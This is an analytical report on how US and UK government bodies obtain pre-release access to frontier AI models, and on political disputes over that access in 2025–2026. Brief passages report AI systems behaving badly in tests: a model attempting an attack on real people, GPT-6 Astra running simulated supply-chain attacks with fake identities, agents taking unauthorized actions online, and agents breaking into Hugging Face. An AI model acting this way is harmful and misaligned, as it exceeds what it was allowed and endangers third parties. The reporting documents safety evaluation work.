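Trump announced the government's new term for AI at a White House meeting with technology leaders on 29 September, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). NIST had retitled its main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), by the following afternoon. The center was using the name CAISSI by 12 October. The name change does not appear to have altered the center's agreements.

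The voluntary pact that six companies signed after the meeting could matter more. Trump asked for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not explained how it will check whether the companies keep their promises, ABC News reported. When a reporter asked about regulation, he said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing. Both normally step in after someone may have broken the law, whereas the center is meant to find problems before a model is released. A company could also point to its audits under the pact as a reason to cooperate less with government testers.

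On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). A day later Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, took over the White House's AI portfolio, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Clayton oversees intelligence agencies including the NSA, so his appointment may strengthen those who want the NSA to lead the testing, although his AI job also covers economic and technology policy.

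The White House has said little about what this means for the center. When the Associated Press asked about CAISSI, the White House didn't answer its specific questions but replied that Trump had formally established the Force and asked his science and technology advisers for a report on AI risks.

#### The center's staff and the White House

On 12 October, The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters relayed this in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. The three officials' names are not public.

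In the same report, a senior Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center six months earlier, which would have been around April. If so, Fall may never have run the center alone. The invitation would explain why Budd addressed his June letter to the two men and only copied Lutnick.

The arrangement may let the center contribute indirectly to the classified process. Executive Order 14409 requires the NSA's director to consult officials including Cairncross and Kratsios, the latter as the president's assistant for science and technology. They could pass the center's technical judgment on to the NSA or overrule it first.

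In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that people at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It isn't clear whether this was a milder form of the October plan or a separate request. The center was still officially part of the Commerce Department. Outsiders can't easily check an informal reporting line, because it needs no published order and doesn't change the organization chart.

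### A $10 million budget

According to the Associated Press, the center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget. That implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million, or about £60 million, a year. The £360 million that The New York Times reported in May would be about six years of funding at that rate.

Gold gives a slightly different American figure, less than $15 million, and estimates the staff at roughly 30. The UK institute has about three times as many people, so it also spends more than twice as much per employee. Some of that money probably goes to computing and outside research, which an institute needs to run large tests instead of only reading companies' results.

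The center is small enough that losing a few people would matter. Moving three to the White House would remove about a tenth of the staff, and they would be among its most senior. The center also has to be selective about which models it tests. If two companies release major models in the same week, it may have to choose between them or test both less thoroughly, even if both offer full access.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. That is a good sign for the agreements, since the center tests OpenAI's own products. But a single capable center that relies on companies' consent would probably also suit OpenAI better than several agencies making separate demands, or a regulator with power to block a release.

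### Muted findings or more influence

Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that the White House could politicize judgments on matters such as cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might change or soften findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued for putting nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes Burns's removal, the deleted notice and the halt to publication as part of a pattern, and concludes that the American testing system has little influence over what happens to models.

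Others expect the center to benefit from being closer to the president, which could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. This is plausible for a small unit several levels down in the Commerce Department that could not keep its own announcement online. A tester who works with Kratsios and Cairncross every day may also find it easier to get a worrying result to someone who can act on it.

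So far the evidence supports the critics on openness. The center publishes less than it did in early 2026, partly because of the White House. No public evidence shows that officials have altered a finding, but secrecy would make such a change hard to detect. The hoped-for money had not arrived by November, though the plan to move the officials was then only a month old.

The critics may overstate how independent the center has been. It was already part of a department run by a member of Trump's cabinet when the White House reportedly forced out its director and when it was told to stop publishing. Moving staff to the White House would make the administration's existing influence over the center more direct.

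Classified testing has a separate advantage wherever the center is housed. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Gold that only the government can adequately measure some risks, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. Government testers can also compare a model's methods with secret knowledge of how foreign hackers work. They couldn't publish such results in full under any administration, but they could say which model they had tested and when.

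The move to the White House could cause more trouble at the next change of president, because an incoming president usually replaces most of the White House staff, while most NIST employees keep their jobs. If the people who know the companies and run the agreements have moved by January 2029, the new administration could inherit the agreements but lose those people.

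## British access through two changes of prime minister and a new name

In May 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street, and each agreed to his request to let the government test new models before release, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). In June he announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes.

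Officials then had to work out what that meant. They asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The companies refused because giving the weights to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, and because they had spent millions protecting their models from theft. The government dropped the request once it realised that testers could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface.

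But tests through a chat interface ran on the companies' own computers, where employees could watch. Some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to pass. The companies agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed not to enter classified information. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said testers could ask about a harmless virus instead, since a model that can give detailed advice on a harmless virus can do the same for a dangerous one.

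### Three versions of the Bletchley promise

The summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 brought in more companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Mistral and xAI. The text they endorsed, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), recognized a growing role for governments in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models "developed within their countries". American companies had developed most of these models, so on a strict reading the text gave Britain little claim to test them.

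A week later, ministers made a stronger statement to Parliament, welcoming commitments from the companies to work with the new institute "to allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models", according to the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

The companies' own wording was weaker than either version. Seven company leaders contributed statements to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Sam Altman said he looked forward to working with the institute, and Meta's Nick Clegg said he wanted to help develop benchmarks, but none of the seven mentioned handing over an unreleased model. UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) noted that it was unclear that day whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Whether a company later broke the Bletchley promise therefore depends on which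 version is used.

### Which companies had given access by mid-2024

By early 2024 the companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a fault, according to Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests*. The government replied that it would share findings "as appropriate" and expected developers to act on any risks before launching, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. This left unclear whether an unfinished test could delay a launch.

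In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said it was "concerned" by suggestions that the institute had been unable to get unreleased models, Computer Weekly reported. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee called on the next government to identify any developers that had refused. *MPs on AI* presents the failure as established, but the committee qualified it with "if true".

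The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), from the same month, supports the committee's worry. In it, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, described "real engagement" from the leading companies but mentioned only one frontier model that his staff had tested before deployment. That model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, since the other two early cases that TIME identified date from that summer or later.

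| Company | Earliest model known to have had a British test before release |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini Ultra, around the start of 2024 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 |
| OpenAI | o1, second half of 2024 |
| Amazon Web Services, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, xAI | None known by the end of 2024 |

"None known" does not mean that a company refused. The Gemini Ultra test became public only in January 2025, when three unnamed people told TIME about it, and other companies may have given access that was never made public. No official list of refusals appears to exist, and the reasons for any refusals can only be inferred. The most likely reasons are the dispute over weights and the questions about delays.

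### After the July 2024 election

Access continued when Labour took power, and probably grew. Anthropic had shared Claude 3.5 Sonnet under Sunak, and shared the upgraded version under Keir Starmer. OpenAI's first known British test also came under Starmer. The companies dealt with many of the same people, since Hogarth, Irving and chief technology officer Jade Leung all stayed.

Oliver Ilott, then the institute's director, and Leung wrote in *Our First Year* that it had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. TIME could confirm pre-release testing for only three of them, so many of the 16 were probably already on sale when tested. Officials wanted more companies to take part and expected legislation to make that easier, according to *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024).

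Labour promised before the election to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In January 2025 the government told MPs that it would consult on this "shortly", according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to put the institute on a statutory footing. That law would have strengthened the institute's role in "leading voluntary collaboration", in wording quoted by the law firm Wiggin, so Parliament could have passed it without obliging any company to hand over a model.

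The promise then faded. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records evidence given in February 2026 by Kanishka Narayan, AI minister since September 2025. Baroness Chakrabarti put it to him that Britain requires prior approval for medicines but not for AI. He replied that AI was more like the internet, and that regulators mostly check compliance after release while the institute studies models beforehand.

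On 16 July 2026, four days before Starmer left office, a minister answered a House of Lords question about AI legislation by pointing to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Two years after the election, the government's access to AI models before release still depended on the companies' goodwill.

One reason, TIME had suggested in January 2025, was that Labour could not risk antagonizing companies able to expand or withdraw a local industry. Ministers preferred to argue that the voluntary system worked. Both explanations could be true, but the second gets weaker each time a company withholds a model.

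### What the 2025 renaming changed

The testing changed less when the institute was renamed in February 2025 than the headline of Meyer (2025), *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, suggests. The government said that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. At its launch in 2023, its remit had ranged from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

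Work on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control continued. Narayan still listed all three in July 2026, although loss of control is the concern people most readily associate with the word "safety". Some research on how AI affects its users also continued, including the 2026 benchmark of whether systems disclose that they are AI.

There is no sign that the testers lost any access after the name change. Anthropic signed its memorandum the day before the change, and two months later OpenAI gave the institute early versions of o3. Ministers' totals are less useful as evidence of access. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Narayan (2025) said the institute had tested "over 30 models" by October 2025. He gave the same figure in April 2026, although the institute had tested more models in between, so he was probably repeating an old number.

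Narayan also said little about what the companies had promised. When an MP asked in March 2026 whether the memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind came with measurable deliverables, Narayan referred the MP to the published texts. Only Google DeepMind's contains a commitment on access to models.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, though it promoted the model as its most capable yet. Two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that this broke a promise to the White House. In July 2023, Google and other companies had pledged to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Google was also one of 16 companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

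In an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI on 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its pledges (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The signatories included the digital rights campaigner Baroness Kidron and the former defence secretary Des Browne. They argued that releasing the model without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent", according to TIME.

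Most coverage of the dispute was about the late report, but the UK institute had also not received Gemini 2.5 Pro before its release, according to TIME's reporting as quoted in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. Google replied that it had shared the model with the institute.

Both statements can be true, because Google could have shared the model after the March launch, when the public could already use a version labeled "experimental". In that case, the British testers got it too late if "release" means the first day the public can use a model. But if "release" means the day a company declares the product finished, a test in April or May still came before it, and Google could say it had kept its word.

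Campaigners worried that Google DeepMind was getting around its commitments by releasing models in a novel way, according to Hersey's *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (2025). UK parliamentarians asked the company to clarify its commitments on deployment and government testing, and to set a timeline for its safety reports, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

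The parliamentarians had a stronger case on publication than on access. Google had promised reports on major public releases, and millions of people could use this model before its report came out. Google's duty to British testers is less clear. The Bletchley text tied outside testing to the country where a company develops its models, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Under the version that ministers gave Parliament, Google DeepMind should have shared the model before launch wherever it was built. Defining release as the first day anyone besides the company and its testers can use a model would have settled the question of timing, but not whether Google had to give British testers access.

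Google DeepMind seems to have given early access again for its next major model. The wording of a written question in January 2026 implied that the company had provided Gemini 3 before deployment. The question was whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026) replied in *Artificial Intelligence* that the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it has access to, citing commercial and security sensitivities.

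### Narayan's evidence of 8 July 2026

Six months later Narayan was much less guarded when he gave evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, according to the transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Charlie Maynard, an MP on the committee, argued that the institute had no legal power to demand models and so wasn't testing any. Narayan answered that Britain was the only country outside the United States with pre-deployment access to closed frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI.

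Maynard asked whether that meant all the models or some. Narayan said he did not know about the first generation, but "for the recent models we have evaluated all the core frontier models" from the three companies.

This is the clearest public statement of British access by a minister, but it leaves a lot out:

- **"Recent" has no starting date.** Gemini 2.5 Pro was more than 15 months old by then, so Narayan's statement could be accurate even though the institute had missed it.
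- **"Core" has no definition.** It presumably covers each company's flagship. It may exclude cheaper versions, specialized models and updates that add new abilities, and Narayan did not say who decides.
- **He named only three companies.** In May he had told the Commons that the institute engaged with "all the frontier companies" before deployment, according to Westminster Brief. The July list leaves out xAI, Meta and Microsoft.
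- **"Evaluated" covers a quick test as well as a thorough one.** It doesn't show how long the testers had or whether they saw the final version.

Maynard pressed the last of these points, saying that the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of GPT-5.5's final configuration and had only interim results for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "compressed testing window". Narayan disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models, pointed to the companies' safety cards and offered the committee more detail. This did not really answer Maynard, who was complaining about how little time the testers had. Narayan later said that Britain got its first look "well before deployment", which is hard to reconcile with a compressed window unless he had other models in mind.

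Narayan was probably right that the three companies' flagship models of early 2026 had some British testing before release, but his words don't support much more than that. On 16 June a minister had told the Lords that the institute tested Mythos and Fable before their launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. A peer had just complained that the institute found ways around the models' safeguards and that Anthropic released the model regardless.

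Narayan described the tests in the past tense and called the ability to get models "very tenuous". In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) paraphrased him as saying that the institute "already receives" access to recent core models, which makes the access sound more settled than he had described it. Narayan still preferred voluntary access to a legal duty, because companies had shared their models in response to the institute's expertise and, to his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained access by statute. He did not rule out legislation, and he conceded that Britain could not stop a release.

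### Burnham's first months

Andy Burnham became prime minister 12 days after that hearing. AI had not been a priority for his team, according to Manthorpe in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, but Burnham reorganized the government's work on it within a week.

Burnham kept Narayan as AI minister, in a job split between the Cabinet Office and a new business department, and let him attend cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *Kanishka Narayan takes on AI sovereignty in Burnham cabinet*. He also broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute. A new AI Taskforce took responsibility for the institute, according to Verdantix's *Andy Burnham Has Centralized AI Policy Within His Office* (2026). The Taskforce's chair, Lord Vallance, reports directly to the prime minister, while the Taskforce as a whole reports to Narayan and the cabinet secretary, according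 to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*.

The institute is now closer to the prime minister, but it answers to a body whose stated purpose is to transform public services and unlock growth. The department that Burnham broke up was also the British party to the memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI. Another part of government has presumably inherited them. Since the memoranda aren't legally binding, uncertainty about who is responsible for them matters mainly because the companies need to know whom to contact.

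The institute's leadership changed around the same time. Adam Beaumont was interim director in May, and Henry de Zoete, who had advised Sunak on AI, was director by early September. Leung, who had joined in October 2023, moved from chief technology officer to vice-chair. She had also been Starmer's AI adviser since August 2025, a role described in the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. Nate Burnikell, the chief strategy officer, had been head of safety in the taskforce that preceded the institute, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. The companies were therefore still dealing with people they knew, several of whom had served under all three prime ministers.

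Testing continued through the handover. The institute tested Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, between 25 and 28 July, within days of Burnham taking office. This shows that the companies still supplied models with reduced safeguards, but not that they were sharing new models before release.

The first known loss of early access under Burnham came in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at Washington's request. The change of prime minister therefore probably doesn't explain it. The Liberal Democrat leader Ed Davey raised the report in the Commons, and Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

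Policy on access had not changed by then, and MPs were losing patience with it. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, and how confident he was in the developers' own testing before release (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to confirm a request for a meeting. The reorganization may explain the delay, but the delay meant that the committee had heard about British access from the minister and not yet from the people doing the testing.

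## The US request to keep new models from British testers

In September 2026 the UK institute did not test a new Anthropic model before its launch, although it was still working with the company. The US government, which is not a party to the British arrangements, had asked American companies to hold new models back from the institute until its own agencies had tested them. The government dropped the request in October, but it is still unclear which models the institute received afterward.

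### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, together with Claude Fable 5.1, the more restricted version of the same model, which anyone could buy access to. Mythos 5.1 was for vetted users, according to Anthropic's system card, and at first only American ones. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

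The Financial Times reported the British institute's exclusion about a week later. It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing, and the company had given the model to similar American organizations, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The news caused concern in the British government and at the institute, Ticong reported. Some in Britain feared that frontier models would be reviewed only in Washington, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

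British testers could still use Fable 5.1 from launch day, like any other customer. But its safeguards make it harder to measure the cyber and biological abilities that most concern the institute, and any fault the testers found would already have reached the public. Mythos 5.1's capabilities also power Claude Security, which Anthropic offers to all its enterprise customers, so British companies could presumably benefit from abilities that their government's testers had not been able to measure.

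OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after Anthropic's launch. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates it as the company's first model with a "Critical" level of cyber capability. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, said his staff had tested Astra before its release (Koopman, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, 2026). So at the start of September the institute had early access to OpenAI's most powerful new model but not to Anthropic's.

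### The request becomes public

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy in the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Politico's sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The request is well attested, but its text and date are not public.

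The American official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. The official added that the companies were American and said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

That is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra three weeks earlier. American agencies may have already finished testing Astra when the British testers received it. OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, so there may have been time for both rounds of testing. Or the official may have made a recent policy sound older than it was. The institute had also tested Claude Opus 5's cyber abilities that summer, as Anthropic reported in the model's July system card.

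Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Anthropic's launch announcement mentioned coordination with the US government but not a request about British testers. Politico concluded that the company appeared to have gone along with the request. That is the most likely reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, though the company has not confirmed it. De Zoete acknowledged that the institute had not received the model but said it still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers".

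#### The claim that Anthropic declined twice

On 25 September the trade publication ITPro wrote that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing for the second time in a month (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). The article connects Politico's report to three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

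The evidence for a second refusal is weak. ITPro asked both companies for confirmation but received no reply before publishing, and its headline says only that they "could" withhold models. The other coverage of Politico's report names only one model that the institute missed, Mythos 5.1. ITPro may have counted the same refusal twice, once when the Financial Times reported it and again when Politico explained the policy behind it.

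The claim could still be right. The request covered new models in general, and Opus 5.5 came out two days before the request became public. De Zoete's acknowledgment is inconclusive, because he may have made it before 22 September. The system card for Opus 5.5 would be better evidence, if it lists who tested the model.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had changed its mind. According to Butcher's (2026) summary of the report in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, the reversal followed lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and would again give the institute access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

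It is unclear why the Telegraph included Google DeepMind, since Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House may have made the same request to Google without anyone reporting it, or the Telegraph may have just listed the three companies that usually share models with the institute.

The British government confirmed the change the next day. According to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026), Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its access. He credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together, and was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

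The Straits Times reported that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The public evidence of the reversal is therefore a newspaper report and a statement by a minister who had reason to present it as a success. The reversal probably did happen, because the White House or the companies could easily have denied a false claim.

It is less clear what the White House agreed to. Companies might now share a model with both governments at once, or American testers might still go first as long as the British get some time before launch. The September request would also have allowed a British test before launch if the American agencies finished early enough, so restoring "early access" could still leave British testers with less time than they used to have.

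The interruption also lasted longer than the 17 days given by Cavanaugh and Camilleri, a figure that matches the gap between the reports in Politico and the Telegraph. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since the model's launch on 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's report, and would normally have received it before launch.

#### Which models the institute received afterward

No public statement appears to confirm that the institute received Mythos 5.1. The reports of 11 and 12 October describe permission to share models, which Anthropic could have had without sending this one. The institute might also have preferred to test a newer model by then.

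It is also unclear whether the institute tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 models before their release. Narayan was confident about what the institute would be able to do, but that isn't evidence that it tested any of these models. The lack of an announcement doesn't show that the institute missed them either, since Britain doesn't routinely disclose which models it has.

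On 23 October, the institute published a study of an older Anthropic model, Mythos 5. The institute examined why Mythos 5 had attempted an attack on real people during the institute's tests in July, and noted that Anthropic had analyzed the behavior separately (AISI, 2026). The study shows that the institute was still working on Anthropic's models after the dispute, but it could have done this work without any new access.

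### How a third party could interrupt the access

A voluntary testing arrangement between Britain and an American company depends on the company's willingness to share its next model. The US government can put pressure on the company by restricting its exports, withholding contracts or making its launches harder. If it asks the company to delay sharing a model, the company can agree without breaking any enforceable promise to Britain. The arrangement then remains formally in force, but British testers don't receive the model.

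The June export controls show why a company might treat such a request as more than advice. The US government had barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and White House officials saw "zero chance" of a British exemption, according to Koopman's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and argued that it undercut global safety and governance.

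The US government had also made requests about individual launches before September. In June the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. By July OpenAI and Anthropic also needed government approval for the lists of organizations that received their restricted models, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disputed that.

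Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House had not published the list of "trusted partners" in the American framework that followed, so it is unclear whether the British institute is one of them. If it is, it may have a recognized place in the queue for new models; otherwise, its access depends on companies and officials agreeing to include it each time.

The US request did not require a change of government in either country. Trump had been president for 20 months, and nothing suggests that the White House acted because Burnham had replaced Starmer. The security of a British agreement therefore depends on American policy as well as British politics. Cooperation between the two countries' testing bodies also gave little protection, since they had published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 only two months earlier.

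### What going second does to the testing window

How much testing time British testers lose depends on how long the American tests take and whether the company moves its launch date. The hypothetical figures below are based on a model that is ready for outside testers 30 days before its planned launch. Thirty days is also the most time that Executive Order 14409 gives the US government before trusted partners receive a model.

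| Hypothetical arrangement | Days for US testers | Days for British testers before launch | Launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both start together | 30 | 30 | On schedule |
| US testers go first for 20 days | 20 | 10 | On schedule |
| US testers go first for 25 days | 25 | 5 | On schedule |
| US testers go first for 30 days | 30 | 0 | On schedule |
| US testers go first for 30 days, and the company waits for Britain | 30 | 10 | 10 days late |

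With a fixed launch date, British testers get only the days left after the American tests, so any American overrun shortens their window by the same number of days. If the Americans planned to take 20 days of a 30-day period but needed 25, the British would have 5 days instead of 10.

Ten days would be enough for the lighter levels of testing that the UK institute planned in 2024, but not for full expert red teaming, which takes several weeks. The company also needs time to act on what the testers find. If repairing a serious fault took a week, British testers would have to report it by the third day. They could still test after launch and publish their results, but customers would already be using the model.

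OpenAI delayed Astra to strengthen its own safeguards, which it considered necessary for the release. Waiting for a foreign government that cannot block the launch is harder to justify to investors, particularly if a competitor is about to release something better.

### Testing at home first or in parallel

The security case for testing at home first depends on what the newest models can do. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a human directing every step. A government that has such a model before anyone else can use it to find and repair flaws in its own networks. Each additional group with access, even a friendly one, adds some risk that the model or a list of flaws will leak.

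This argument is strongest if American agencies use the head start to repair systems, because they gain little from making British testers wait if they only measure the model. No public evidence shows which they did in September.

The argument is also rather weak for Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had already given the model to a group of American organizations. British government testers with years of experience handling unreleased models were probably not a greater risk than all of those organizations. The testers also usually work on the AI companies' own computers, so they don't need a copy that someone could steal.

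Theft from the companies may be the larger danger. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, who was no longer the institute's chief scientist by October, told The Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from Britain removes only a small part of the risk. It could also leave British officials less prepared if a hostile government stole the model and used it against them.

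In the institute's July tests, agents took unauthorized actions on the open internet. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, and has since improved its monitoring and the isolation of its tests. American companies had similar accidents in their own tests, so the incident is a stronger argument for safer testing everywhere than for making Britain wait. No American official is known to have cited the incident as a reason for the request.

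Parallel testing gives both teams more time and makes it more likely that one will catch something the other missed. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, so they can help developers find security problems such as jailbreaks.

The British work on Astra illustrates what a second team can contribute. In 29.2% of the institute's simulations, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's systems depend on. It created fake identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). American testers may have found the same thing, but the public would probably not have heard about it from them because the US center had stopped publishing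 its reports on American models. But Constantin's article appeared almost four weeks after Astra's launch, and it is unclear whether OpenAI knew of this result before then.

Under parallel testing, the United States loses the chance to repair its own systems before British testers get the model, and company staff have to support two government teams at once, often in the busy last weeks before a launch. Testing in sequence avoids both problems, but it gives British testers less time, reduces the chance of fixing what they find before launch, and makes Britain's early warning depend on how quickly American agencies work.

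The security argument could justify a short American head start on models with new cyber abilities. It supports the September request much less well, because that request reportedly had no time limit and, according to the official, applied to every new frontier model.

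## Whether companies kept sharing models during disputes with Washington

There is no public evidence that Anthropic or OpenAI withheld a model from the US government, although Anthropic had two disputes with it in 2026. The government was testing Anthropic's models under a voluntary agreement when it took two unprecedented actions against the company. In February it told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and in June it forced the company's two newest models off the market. Either dispute could have led Anthropic to stop sharing new models with American testers, and OpenAI might have become more cautious after seeing them.

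### What a company has to trust

A company that lets government testers examine an unreleased model risks losing secrets. Testers don't usually hold the model's weights, but they may learn how its safeguards work and where they fail. Testers also see unreleased products from several competing companies, and some have worked for one of those companies or may later.

The company also needs the testing to be competent and fair. A new model's ability to write attack code means little if older models can write the same code, so a careless comparison could make one company's product look uniquely dangerous. Finally, the company must trust officials to use the findings to get faults fixed rather than to penalize it.

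Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, includes confidentiality rules that address concerns about trade secrets. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) noted that developers might still face questions about trade secrets, pressure over government contracts, and scrutiny of how they choose trusted partners. Testing under the order is voluntary, but officials can restrict a model under other laws, and they did so ten days after Trump signed the order.

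### The dispute with the Defense Department

The first dispute was about how the military could use Claude, not about testing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In fall 2025, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

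On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing business with the company.

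Anthropic sued on 9 March. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names as a defendant the Commerce Department, the parent of the US center that tested Anthropic's models. At the start, the complaint lists examples of agencies cutting ties with the company, including the Treasury and the State Department but not Commerce. On 26 March the judge temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one of the Defense Department's two designations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

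#### Whether testing stopped

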